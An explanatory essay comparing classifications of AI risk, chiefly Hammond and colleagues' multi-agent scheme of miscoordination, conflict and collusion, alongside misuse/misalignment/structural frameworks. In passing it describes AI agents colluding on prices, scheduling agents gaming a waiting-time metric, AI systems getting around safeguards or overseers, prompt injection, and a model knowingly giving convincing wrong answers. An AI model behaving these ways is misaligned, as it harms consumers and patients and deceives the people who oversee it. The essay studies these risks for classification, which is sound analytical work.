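# Miscoordination, conflict and collusion compared with other classifications of AI risk

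## What a classification of AI risks does

A classification of AI risks, or taxonomy, divides the ways AI could cause harm into named categories. A company can use one as a checklist when it reviews a product, a regulator can use one to decide which harms a rule should cover, and a researcher can use one to find problems that few people work on. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) have so far collected 74 such frameworks, nearly all from after 2020, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They found that authors often use one word for different problems. For example, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They also found that the average framework covers only eight of the 24 kinds of risk they distinguish.

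Only 7% of the frameworks cover the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report led by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed a classification for these risks. They sort the failures of interacting AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some autonomy) into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Roughly, miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to work together, and collusion is when agents work together in unwanted ways. Whether this improves on older ways of dividing up AI risk depends on what a classification is for and how it works.

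### A sorting procedure

A classification of AI risks can be thought of as a procedure with three parts. A scope rule determines which risks are included. A sorting question determines where each included risk goes, and the categories are the possible answers to that question.

A classification's scope rule determines which risks it sorts at all. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so they don't classify the problem of one system pursuing the wrong goal, which has occupied much of AI safety research. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead requires that AI technology harm a whole society, or individuals and groups on a sufficiently wide scale. Two trading programs that interact badly and ruin one small investor would meet only the first rule, while one misaligned system that shuts down a national power grid would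 meet only the second. Leaving a risk out of a classification doesn't imply thinking it unimportant, and Hammond and colleagues say as much about single-system alignment.

Classifications also differ in how they structure their sorting questions. Hammond and colleagues combine two: whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and how far the agents' goals agree. Critch and Russell use a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. With either method, the description of a risk must contain enough information to answer the questions, and often it doesn't. When Slattery and colleagues tried to record who or what causes each of their risks, whether they do so on purpose, and when, 136 entries gave too little information. They discarded another 87 as not being risks, such as an entry that read "Governance - Regulation"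 and did not explain what was dangerous about regulation.

### Exhaustive, exclusive, useful

A set of categories is exhaustive if every admitted risk fits at least one category, and mutually exclusive if no risk fits more than one. A set can have either property without the other. The age groups "under forty" and "over thirty" together cover every adult but overlap, while "under thirty" and "over forty" don't overlap but miss people in their thirties.

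Adding a category called "Other" is an easy way to make a scheme exhaustive. Slattery and colleagues do this in one of their two taxonomies, where each risk gets exactly one label for the entity that causes it: human, AI or other. About 21% of the risks they coded ended up in "Other", which includes both risks that arise from interactions between humans and AI systems and risks whose source the original authors left vague. The category therefore groups some of the more interesting cases with the badly described ones.

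Critch and Russell borrow a method from fault tree analysis to make their classification exhaustive. Safety engineers start with an event they want to prevent and branch on conditions, such as whether a subsystem works. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points of the tree together cover every case. A yes-or-no question does this only if it makes sense for every case that reaches it. Critch and Russell criticize an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy (2015), which separates risks that arise intentionally from those that arise by mistake or from a system's environment, because it presumes that the creators of a system share one intention. Where several systems with different makers interact, there may be no shared intention. Critch and Russell's own first category, for harms with no single accountable creator, is meant to cover these cases, and they describe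 it as a hedge.

Critch and Russell also say that exhaustiveness is worth little by itself, and that a taxonomy is useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or helpful interventions. Sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would produce two categories that cover everything and do not overlap, but nobody would learn anything from them.

By that standard, a scheme can be useful even if its categories overlap or leave gaps. Slattery and colleagues observe that many taxonomies give up exclusivity to gain coverage, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that part of their own scheme may be neither exhaustive nor exclusive. Overlap causes problems mainly when someone wants to count risks or divide up work, because a risk that fits two categories gets counted twice, or two teams each assume the other is handling it.

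### Four things to sort by

Suppose a delivery van runs into the back of a stationary car. A mechanic finds worn brake pads on the van, and the police record a rear-end impact. A hospital treats the car's driver for a neck injury, and a court holds the delivery company liable because it skipped the van's last two services. The mechanic has classified the crash by its source, the police by the form the failure took, the hospital by the harm that resulted, and the court by who was responsible.

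All of these answers are correct, and none determines the others. Worn brakes might have sent the van into a ditch instead, and a driver looking at a phone might have caused the same impact with perfect brakes. Which answer matters depends on the task. Someone trying to prevent the next collision will care about the brakes, and someone planning hospital beds will care about the injuries. A list that mixes these kinds of answer can put one event under several headings. If a road safety agency kept its statistics under "brake failure", "neck injury" and "negligence", this collision would belong under all three.

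Lists of AI risks often put causes and their effects side by side as if they were the same kind of category. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about software that monitors AI agents, gives the example of prompt injection and unauthorized access. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, is a source of risk, and unauthorized access can result from it. *AgentDoG* therefore gives each event three labels, for the source of the risk, the failure in the agent's behaviour and the real-world harm. The three are hard to keep apart, and the paper itself places unauthorized access under harm in its introduction and under behaviour a page later.

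*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar complaint about Slattery and colleagues, whose second taxonomy is supposed to sort risks by their effects but includes a domain called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The complaint seems fair, because that domain includes lack of transparency, which can lead to harm but is not itself a harm.

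The three labels in *AgentDoG* leave out responsibility, which is the main criterion for Critch and Russell. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. This can separate otherwise identical events, such as a collision where the company knew about the brakes and one where it did not. Grey and Segerie (2025) combine two criteria in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. They sort risks by what they call causal responsibility, which can lie with people who use AI to do harm, with the AI system itself, or with no single actor, and then rate severity as a second dimension. They don't claim that any one categorization is best.

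### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, conflict and collusion "failure modes" and add seven "risk factors" that can lead to them. Both terms come from older fields, where they have fairly precise meanings.

"Failure mode" is a term from reliability engineering. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* traces the formal method of analysing failure modes to an American military procedure of 1949. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". It distinguishes the mode from the failure cause, which is the underlying process or defect, and the failure effect, which is the consequence for the equipment. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993)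 gives the example of a transistor in which a crack in the silicon die interrupts the current. The open circuit is the failure mode, because an engineer can observe it from outside with a meter, and the crack is the mechanism behind it.

Engineers also expect a part's failure modes to divide up all its failures. For one common type of transistor, the manual attributes 57% of failures to leakage, 34% to a low breakdown voltage and 9% to an open circuit. If the list of modes is complete, the shares must add up to 100%. But what counts as a mode depends on the level of analysis. An open circuit is a failure mode of the transistor, but to someone repairing a radio with that transistor in it, the open circuit is the cause of the radio's silence.

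Hammond and colleagues use the term more loosely. Miscoordination and conflict differ in what the agents are trying to achieve, so an observer can't tell them apart just by watching two agents get in each other's way, whereas an open circuit is visible.

The term "risk factor" comes from the study of disease, and its history is disputed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Collecting and Applying Data to Reduce Risks*, life insurers had measured by 1911 how strongly occupation, build and family history were associated with early death. The usual history runs from these insurers to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*, a statement from the American Society for Preventive Cardiology, credits the study's former director William Kannel with coining the term in a 1961 paper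 that linked high cholesterol and high blood pressure to later heart disease. Jones and Oppenheimer (2018), who searched the full text of old medical publications, call this history plausible but incorrect.

The meaning of "risk factor" isn't quite settled either. One definition, quoted in *Erectile Dysfunction Is a Hallmark of Cardiovascular Disease*, requires only that an attribute or exposure be associated with a higher probability of some outcome. *Behavior, nutrition and lifestyle in a comprehensive health and disease paradigm* reserves the term for conditions that help cause a disease. It calls a variable that merely accompanies the disease a "risk marker", because changing the marker may not change the risk. AI researchers need the stricter definition because they propose to reduce risk by acting on the factors.

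Unlike the failure modes of a transistor, risk factors don't sort cases into separate categories. A patient can have both high cholesterol and high blood pressure, and either can contribute to several diseases. The risk factors in Hammond and colleagues' classification work the same way. Information asymmetry, where one agent knows something another does not, can lead to miscoordination between agents with the same goal and to conflict between agents with competing goals.

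### Goals, principals and the Pareto frontier

The remaining terms come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Here $u_1(x)$ and $u_2(x)$ denote how good an outcome $x$ is for each of two agents.

In a common-interest setting, the agents assign the same value to each outcome, so $u_1(x) = u_2(x)$ for every $x$. Two relay teammates who win or lose together are in this position, at least if neither cares about personal glory. Two runners competing for the only gold medal are not, because they want the same thing but only one can have it. In a constant-sum setting, $u_1(x) + u_2(x)$ is the same for every outcome, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, as in chess. Everything in between is mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' goals partly overlap, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.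 Hammond and colleagues expect most real interactions to be mixed-motive.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. Suppose two agents negotiate over the use of a warehouse and can end up with benefits of (5, 5), (8, 2) or (3, 3). The outcome (3, 3) is off the frontier because both agents would do better at (5, 5). The other two are on it, including the lopsided (8, 2), because any move away from (8, 2) would leave the first agent worse off. The frontier therefore shows whether an outcome wastes possible benefits, regardless of whether it is fair.

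How much agents can waste depends on the setting. When they have common interests, only the best available outcome (or several equally good ones) lies on the frontier. In a constant-sum setting, every outcome does, because any gain for one agent is a loss for the other. Agents with completely opposed goals therefore have no joint gain to miss, which is why Hammond and colleagues, who define conflict by reference to the frontier, have no category for their failure to cooperate.

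A principal is the person, group or organisation that an agent acts for. Common interests are most likely to arise when one principal deploys many agents on a shared task, but each agent may instead have its own principal. Critch and Russell ask about the people who created the technology, and a principal may not be one of them. For example, a shopper whose AI assistant haggles over a price is a principal but did not build the assistant.

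### The schemes

Hammond and colleagues (2025) sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. David Manheim (2019) also deals specifically with multi-agent failures, but explains them by over-optimization, in which a system pursues its target so hard that its behaviour departs from what its designers intended. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) added structural risk to the older categories of misuse and accident. Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2025) split accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Grey and Segerie (2025) use the categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Critch and Russell (2023) sort societal-scale harms into six types by the accountability and intentions of the technology's creators. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) trace catastrophic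 risks to four sources: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

These schemes place the same risk differently, so they cannot be compared by matching category names. Competition between AI developers, for example, is one of the four sources of risk in Hendrycks and colleagues. Grey and Segerie leave it out of their main categories and treat it as an "amplifier" that makes every risk more likely and more severe, much like a risk factor in epidemiology. Slattery and colleagues file it under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that the competitors in Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly firms and states, which makes much of this competition peripheral to a scheme about interacting AI agents.

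## Sorting multi-agent failures by the agents' goals

Hammond and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that an individual AI system acts on the values and preferences of its principal. They expect the risks in their scheme to remain even if somebody solved alignment. For example, if two governments want different things, their negotiating agents can end up in a harmful dispute even though each serves its government faithfully. Hammond and colleagues also argue that capable, aligned agents can do enormous damage even when their goals are almost the same.

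The scope rule takes some judgement to apply, because a risk that a single system could pose still counts if it becomes much harder to handle, or changes in kind, when there are several systems. One of their own experiments is a borderline case. They had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as a version for teenagers. After each rewrite, they tested GPT-3.5 on ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

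Hammond and colleagues present this loss of facts as a risk of AI networks, in which one outlet's system rewrites another's output. But a single model did all the rewriting, and a newspaper that put one story through one model eight times would presumably lose just as many facts. The case for including it is that few editors would rewrite a story that many times on purpose, whereas a network of outlets could do so without anyone keeping count.

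### Two questions

The first question in sorting a failure is whether people want the agents to cooperate. If they don't, as with competing sellers, any cooperation counts as collusion. The agents' goals matter only if people do want cooperation. The failure is then miscoordination if the goals are identical and conflict if they partly overlap.

The classification has no category for agents with completely opposed goals that people would like to see cooperate, since they have nothing to gain as a group from cooperating. With more than two agents, this is only true of the group as a whole. Hammond noted when presenting a draft of the work that smaller groups can still cooperate. When three agents divide ten units by majority vote, two of them can agree to take five each and leave the third with nothing. Whether there is anything to gain from cooperation, and therefore how the case is classified,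 depends on which agents one includes.

### Miscoordination

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor, and each must choose whether to keep left or keep right. If they make the same choice, they get past each other and each gains 1. Otherwise they block each other and both gain 0. Their goals are identical, since every outcome gives both robots the same amount. But left-left and right-right are equally good, so the payoffs give neither robot a reason to prefer one side. If each picks at random, they block each other half the time and each gains 0.5 on average, instead of the possible 1. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by this kind of shortfall from the best outcome.

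If the robots can talk, the problem is easy to solve. One announces that it will keep left, and since it has no reason to lie and the other has no reason to ignore it, both keep left. A convention also works if both robots follow the same one. Two robots with opposite conventions block each other every time, which is worse than choosing sides at random.

Hammond and colleagues tested this with driving rules. They fine-tuned (trained further on specialized examples) one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A GPT-4 model described an image of the scene in words, and the two GPT-3.5 models each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. Two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 blocked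 the ambulance in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair blocked it in 31.

The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the researchers had trained the two models to move to opposite sides. The ordinary models also had an advantage because they were copies of each other and so likely to make the same choice. The experiment shows that training each model for its own country can make the two much worse at coordinating, but not how often such clashes would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues caution that it leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the failure rates are mostly of historical interest.

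The problem seems to extend beyond fixed conventions. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to divide work among themselves. Coordination broke down most severely when the instructions only partly specified the agents' roles. Agents with clear roles did better, but so did agents whose roles were entirely ambiguous. With partial instructions, each agent guessed where the others' jobs ended and adapted to that guess, but these guesses conflicted.

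Two agents rarely have exactly the same goals, so Hammond and colleagues allow goals that are approximately identical, such as those of two autonomous cars on the same road. Each car might gain a little by getting ahead of the other, but both would lose far more in a collision. This makes sense, but it blurs the boundary with conflict. Suppose the first robot in the corridor gains 1 from left-left and 0.9 from right-right, and the second robot gains 0.9 and 1. If they block each other, most people would still call it miscoordination. If the gains were 5 and 1 for the first robot and 1 and 5 for the second, a standoff would look like conflict. Hammond and colleagues don't say where between these cases miscoordination becomes conflict.

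### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. The standard example in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fishing fleets share a lake, and each can either hold back or overfish. The table gives fleet A's gain first and fleet B's second.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
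| A overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains more by overfishing whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B overfishes. The same is true for B. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. The outcome (1, 1) is therefore off the frontier and counts as conflict.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" far more broadly than most people do. Their examples include wars and lawsuits, but also the depletion of a shared resource and races to the bottom on legislation. Another is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which leaves tables empty but which few people would call a conflict. They acknowledge that others use the word more narrowly, but chose it because the obvious alternative, "cooperation failure", would also cover miscoordination.

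The definition also excludes some outcomes that people would ordinarily call conflict. Suppose fleet A overfishes while B holds back, so that A gets 5 and B gets 0. No other outcome in the table would help B without hurting A, so (5, 0) lies on the frontier and isn't conflict. More generally, exploitation of any severity doesn't count as conflict if the outcome lies on the frontier.

This is a problem for some of Hammond and colleagues' own examples. They list extortion as a form of conflict, but if the victim pays, the payment only moves money from one party to the other. The outcome falls off the frontier when the extortionist carries out a threat, or when both sides put effort into threats and defences. They also count as conflict a case where a trading program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark for profit. By their definition, this qualifies only if the manipulation destroyed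 value, for example by preventing useful trades, rather than just shifting profits between traders. They discuss strong agents exploiting weak ones under the ethical implications of multi-agent systems, not as a failure mode.

It is also unclear whether a failure counts as conflict only if the agents' differing goals caused it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the scheme, defines conflict as "failure to cooperate due to differing goals". The definition based on the Pareto frontier does not require the goals to be the cause. If a buyer and a seller would both have accepted a price of 50, but a network fault kept the offer from arriving, their goals differ and the outcome is off the frontier. This failure is a conflict under the formal definition but not under the foundation's summary. The summary seems closer to the category's purpose, because better incentives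 would not have prevented the failure.

#### Sharing a lake

Hammond and colleagues' main evidence on shared resources comes from GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024). *Theory of Scene* (2026), a paper on coordination between language models, describes the simulation's rules. A group of agents shares a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. In the original version, the agents can also talk and negotiate between rounds.

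With five agents and a full lake, each can safely take 10 fish per round. That leaves 50, which double to 100, and over 12 rounds every agent gets at least 120 fish. If each takes 12 instead, the lake recovers to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second. In the third round the agents take the last 40, so each ends up with 32 fish in total, almost three quarters fewer than if they had all taken 10 per round.

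Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on this game and on equivalent ones about pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models achieved a survival rate of 54%, so the agents exhausted the resource in nearly half of the cases. Hammond and colleagues describe a spiral in which one agent takes too much, the others respond by taking more, and the resource runs out faster.

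Newer results exist, but none is directly comparable. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed seven fish per round to stay in the game, or 35 in total, and the lake could sustainably supply 50. Yet only 52.5% of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. In 72.5% of runs, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, which is probably the better comparison with the older 54%. These results suggest that newer models still often ruin a shared resource when they don't need to, but the added risk of starvation makes it hard to say whether they have improved.

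In a variant of the experiment, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, but the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made.

Rehm also tested a lake that shrank until it could supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents but not five. Agents often proposed laws to exile a member but rarely passed them, and nearly all the communities ended in starvation or collapse. An exile that saves the other four can lie on the Pareto frontier, because keeping the fifth agent would leave the others without enough food. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, an exile on the frontier would not count as conflict, but a community that refuses to exile anyone and needlessly exhausts its lake would be in conflict.

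### Collusion

Now suppose the two fleets are instead two sellers of the same product, with the same payoffs. Pricing high corresponds to holding back, and pricing low corresponds to overfishing. If both price high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0. If both price low, each earns 1. Suppose also that consumers gain 8 when both sellers price low and 0 when both price high. The total for sellers and consumers is then 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 with low prices and 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 with high prices. An agreement to keep prices high raises the sellers' joint earnings from 2 to 6 but lowers the total from 10 to 6.

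The sellers and the fleets have the same payoff structure. An agreement to hold back counts as avoiding conflict for the fleets, and the corresponding agreement counts as collusion for the sellers, only because of how each affects everyone else. One therefore can't tell collusion from welcome cooperation by studying the agents alone.

The same methods also sustain both cooperation and collusion. Suppose the sellers set prices repeatedly, and each will price low forever once the other has done so. A seller that undercuts gains 2 extra in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it expects more than one further round on average, undercutting leaves it worse off. The fleets could use the same threat to protect their lake. An AI developer who makes agents better at sustaining cooperation should therefore expect them to become better at collusion too, unless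 something else restrains them. Hammond and colleagues also ask whether agents with similar training data might reason about one another more easily, and so cooperate or collude more.

This classification depends heavily on whether cooperation is desirable, and Hammond and colleagues give no rule for deciding that. In the example, the sellers together gain 4 from high prices, so the total falls only because consumers lose more than 4. If consumers lost 3, high prices would raise the total but still leave consumers worse off. The Pareto frontier can't settle the matter either. Once consumers are counted, both outcomes are on the frontier, because lowering prices hurts the sellers and raising them hurts consumers. Someone has to decide whose losses matter more, or follow existing law on the question. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between simulated sellers, notes that Idowu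 and colleagues (2026) list the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem in preventing collusion.

Collusion traditionally means secret cooperation at the expense of others, usually in breach of some law or ethical standard. Hammond and colleagues use the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, for three reasons. It may be hard to say whether a simple pricing program intends anything. Some forms of AI collusion may not yet be illegal. And the usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may not hold for systems that communicate in unfamiliar ways. Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is pricing programs at German petrol stations.

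#### Jointly misaligned agents

The definition also covers agents that already share a goal, if people don't want them to work together towards it. Hammond and colleagues describe such agents as "jointly misaligned", although they exclude alignment from their scope.

Suppose a hospital group deploys 20 scheduling agents, all told to minimize recorded waiting times. The agents learn to transfer patients between clinics because each transfer restarts the clock, and patients end up waiting longer. This is collusion, because the agents are cooperating in a way nobody wants. But if a single agent handled scheduling for all 20 clinics and did the same thing, the scope rule would exclude the harm as an ordinary alignment problem. Whether the scheme covers the harm therefore depends on how many agents the engineers install, which can be a fairly arbitrary choice because software is easy to copy.

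Hammond and colleagues could reply that joint misalignment is in scope only where having several agents makes a real difference. They argue that groups can have dangerous abilities or goals that no member has alone. That limit would keep the two rules consistent, but someone would have to compare every case of collusion with a hypothetical single agent before including it.

#### Is conflict a failure?

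*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, objects more generally that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", because the agents do not reach their objectives. On this view, conflict and collusion are to be expected from agents that maximize their own utility. Shared communication standards and better error handling can therefore reduce miscoordination, but they won't stop agents from conflicting or colluding when that raises their utility.

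The practical advice seems right, at least where differing goals cause the conflict. The fleets could communicate perfectly and still overfish. But the paper divides the failures in the wrong place. When both fleets overfish, each gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3, so they too fall short of their objectives. Only colluding agents achieve their objectives, and they do so by harming someone else.

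### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues use their seven risk factors to explain how failures come about. They describe these factors as mechanisms largely independent of the agents' exact incentives.

Information asymmetries exist when some agents know relevant things that others don't. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 8. The lowest price the seller would accept is either 2 or 7, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If the buyer offers 7, the seller always accepts and the buyer gains 1. If the buyer offers 2, the seller accepts half the time, and the buyer gains 6 from a sale, for an average gain of 3. The buyer therefore does better to offer 2, and half the time a sale that could have benefited both doesn't take place.

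Network effects arise from how agents are connected. In the rewritten news articles, for example, each rewrite passed on the errors of the one before. A single flaw can also make many agents fail together if they all run on the same underlying model.

Selection pressures determine which traits survive as developers train, copy and discard systems. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), groups of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated around 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. These are old versions, so the ranking is probably weak evidence about current models. But the experiment shows that systems with similar abilities can respond very differently to the same pressure.

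Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adapting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both had priced a biology textbook at about $24 million. Prices can climb this way if, for example, one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the rival always charges 1% less than the first. Each full cycle then raises both prices by about 29%.

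Agents that can't trust each other's promises may miss agreements that would help them all, but agents that can commit themselves to a course of action may also make believable threats or be unable to back out of a mistake. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, an automated system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system could deter an attack only because it left little room for anyone to intervene, which also made it dangerous.

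Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that are each built only to increase engagement or filter content, but together systematically shift users' political views. They say this factor is speculative and know of no case in which advanced AI agents have shown a clearly risky form of it.

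The last factor, multi-agent security, covers attacks that use many agents or target the connections between them. A present-day forerunner is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with more traffic than any one of them could produce.

Hammond and colleagues say that the seven factors aren't exhaustive and can overlap. For example, a conflict might start because one side has private information, escalate because each side keeps reacting to the other, and continue because neither trusts the other to keep a truce. In the talk on the draft, Hammond listed problems with training data as an eighth factor. The published version covers traits that models pick up from human data under the factor of selection pressures.

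### Failures without a failure mode

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the scheme with 13 case studies, and a table shows which failure modes and risk factors each one represents. Five are examples of conflict, two of collusion and one, the driving experiment, of miscoordination. The table lists no failure mode for the other five: the rewritten news articles, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, a set of attacks that spread from one AI agent to the next, and two cases in which AI systems get around safeguards or overseers.

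All 13 cases have at least one risk factor, and eight have two. No case has more than one failure mode, and not every case has one.

Hammond and colleagues left this gap deliberately. They explain that many multi-agent risks come from agents that are incompetent or vulnerable, rather than from agents that competently pursue their goals, and they discuss these risks under the risk factors. That placement is reasonable for the news articles, because each rewrite followed its instructions and whether the models' goals agreed had no bearing on the result.

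But it means the risk factors are used in two ways. Hammond and colleagues introduce them as the mechanisms by which the failure modes arise, yet none of the failure modes applies in these five cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement is worded more carefully. It describes the factors as leading to the three failures "among others", though it doesn't name the others.

One could add a fourth failure mode for incompetence and vulnerability. Anyone using the scheme would then first have to decide whether the agents were competently pursuing their goals, which would call into question how some cases are already classified. For example, the number of fish left in a lake doesn't show why a group of agents exhausted it. If they miscalculated how quickly fish reproduce, the problem is incompetence, but if they knew the safe limit and exceeded it anyway, the problem is conflict.

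Separate tests of the agents' reasoning can help sort these failures. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers eleven language models in a shared-resource game where some agents have more power than others. Several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, scored almost perfectly on some of the reasoning tasks underlying the game but did worse at sustaining the resource. Poor arithmetic is probably not the main explanation for those models' results, which makes conflict more plausible. However, a model that can work out the safe limit when asked may still fail to do so while playing.

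## Sorting by misuse, misalignment and structure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives, whereas an older approach sorts them by who or what went wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the version that prevailed at the time, which divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car crashes because its software interprets its surroundings incorrectly.

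Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed a great deal, because it tends to draw attention only to the last step before the harm. Policymakers who think in these terms will punish the person who misused the system or write guidelines for the engineers who built it, but the chain of causes is often much longer. One of their examples is the railways in the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. According to a prominent but disputed interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about the war and widen it.

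Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology and its environment, including people's incentives, affect each other. AI can change the environment for the worse. For example, a country can deter a nuclear attack if it could still strike back afterwards. If AI helped a rival find its hidden missiles and submarines, the country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if it played no part in the fighting. They offer this as an illustration and say its plausibility remains to be seen.

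The environment can also make AI more dangerous. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

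### The last sufficient cause

These categories roughly sort harms by whose intention or error was the last sufficient cause. To find that cause, one works backwards from the harm until one reaches something that was enough to bring it about in the circumstances. The case is misuse if that was a person's wish to do harm, an accident if it was an AI system doing something nobody intended, and structural if no single actor's malice or error was enough.

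Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. They compare structural risks to avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. Suppose 50 skiers cross a slope, and each independently has a 5% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92.3%. If one skier stayed at home, it would fall only to 91.9%. If the slope were less steep and each of the 50 skiers had a 1% chance, it would fall to about 39%.

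These two tests can give different results. If a skier sets off an avalanche, that skier's error was enough to cause it given the state of the snow, so the event looks like an accident. But the risk was structural, because someone else would probably have set it off later. The result of the second test also depends on how many people are involved. With only two skiers on the original slope, keeping one at home nearly halves the risk, from 9.75% to 5%.

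### Three current versions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Grey and Segerie use misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last categories in these lists differ more than their names suggest.

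| | Definition of the structural or systemic category | Mentions interacting AI systems? | What happens to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems", where changing one person or system would not have prevented the harm | Yes | Set aside as out of scope |
| Grey and Segerie | Risks from "AI integration with complex global systems, creating emergent threats no single actor intended" | No | Pursued at length, including power concentration and mass unemployment |
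| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Risks from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy" | No | Pursued for labour markets and human autonomy |

The only definition that mentions interactions between AI systems therefore comes from Shah and colleagues, who set the category aside. They explain that structural risks often each need their own solution, and that many require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They still expect some of their technical work to help. For example, if developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

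Shah and colleagues define their areas by which kinds of safeguards help, and they consider only harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. They split the old accident category by whether the AI system knows it is causing harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong. In a mistake, the system causes harm unknowingly. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, can make severe harm from them much less likely.

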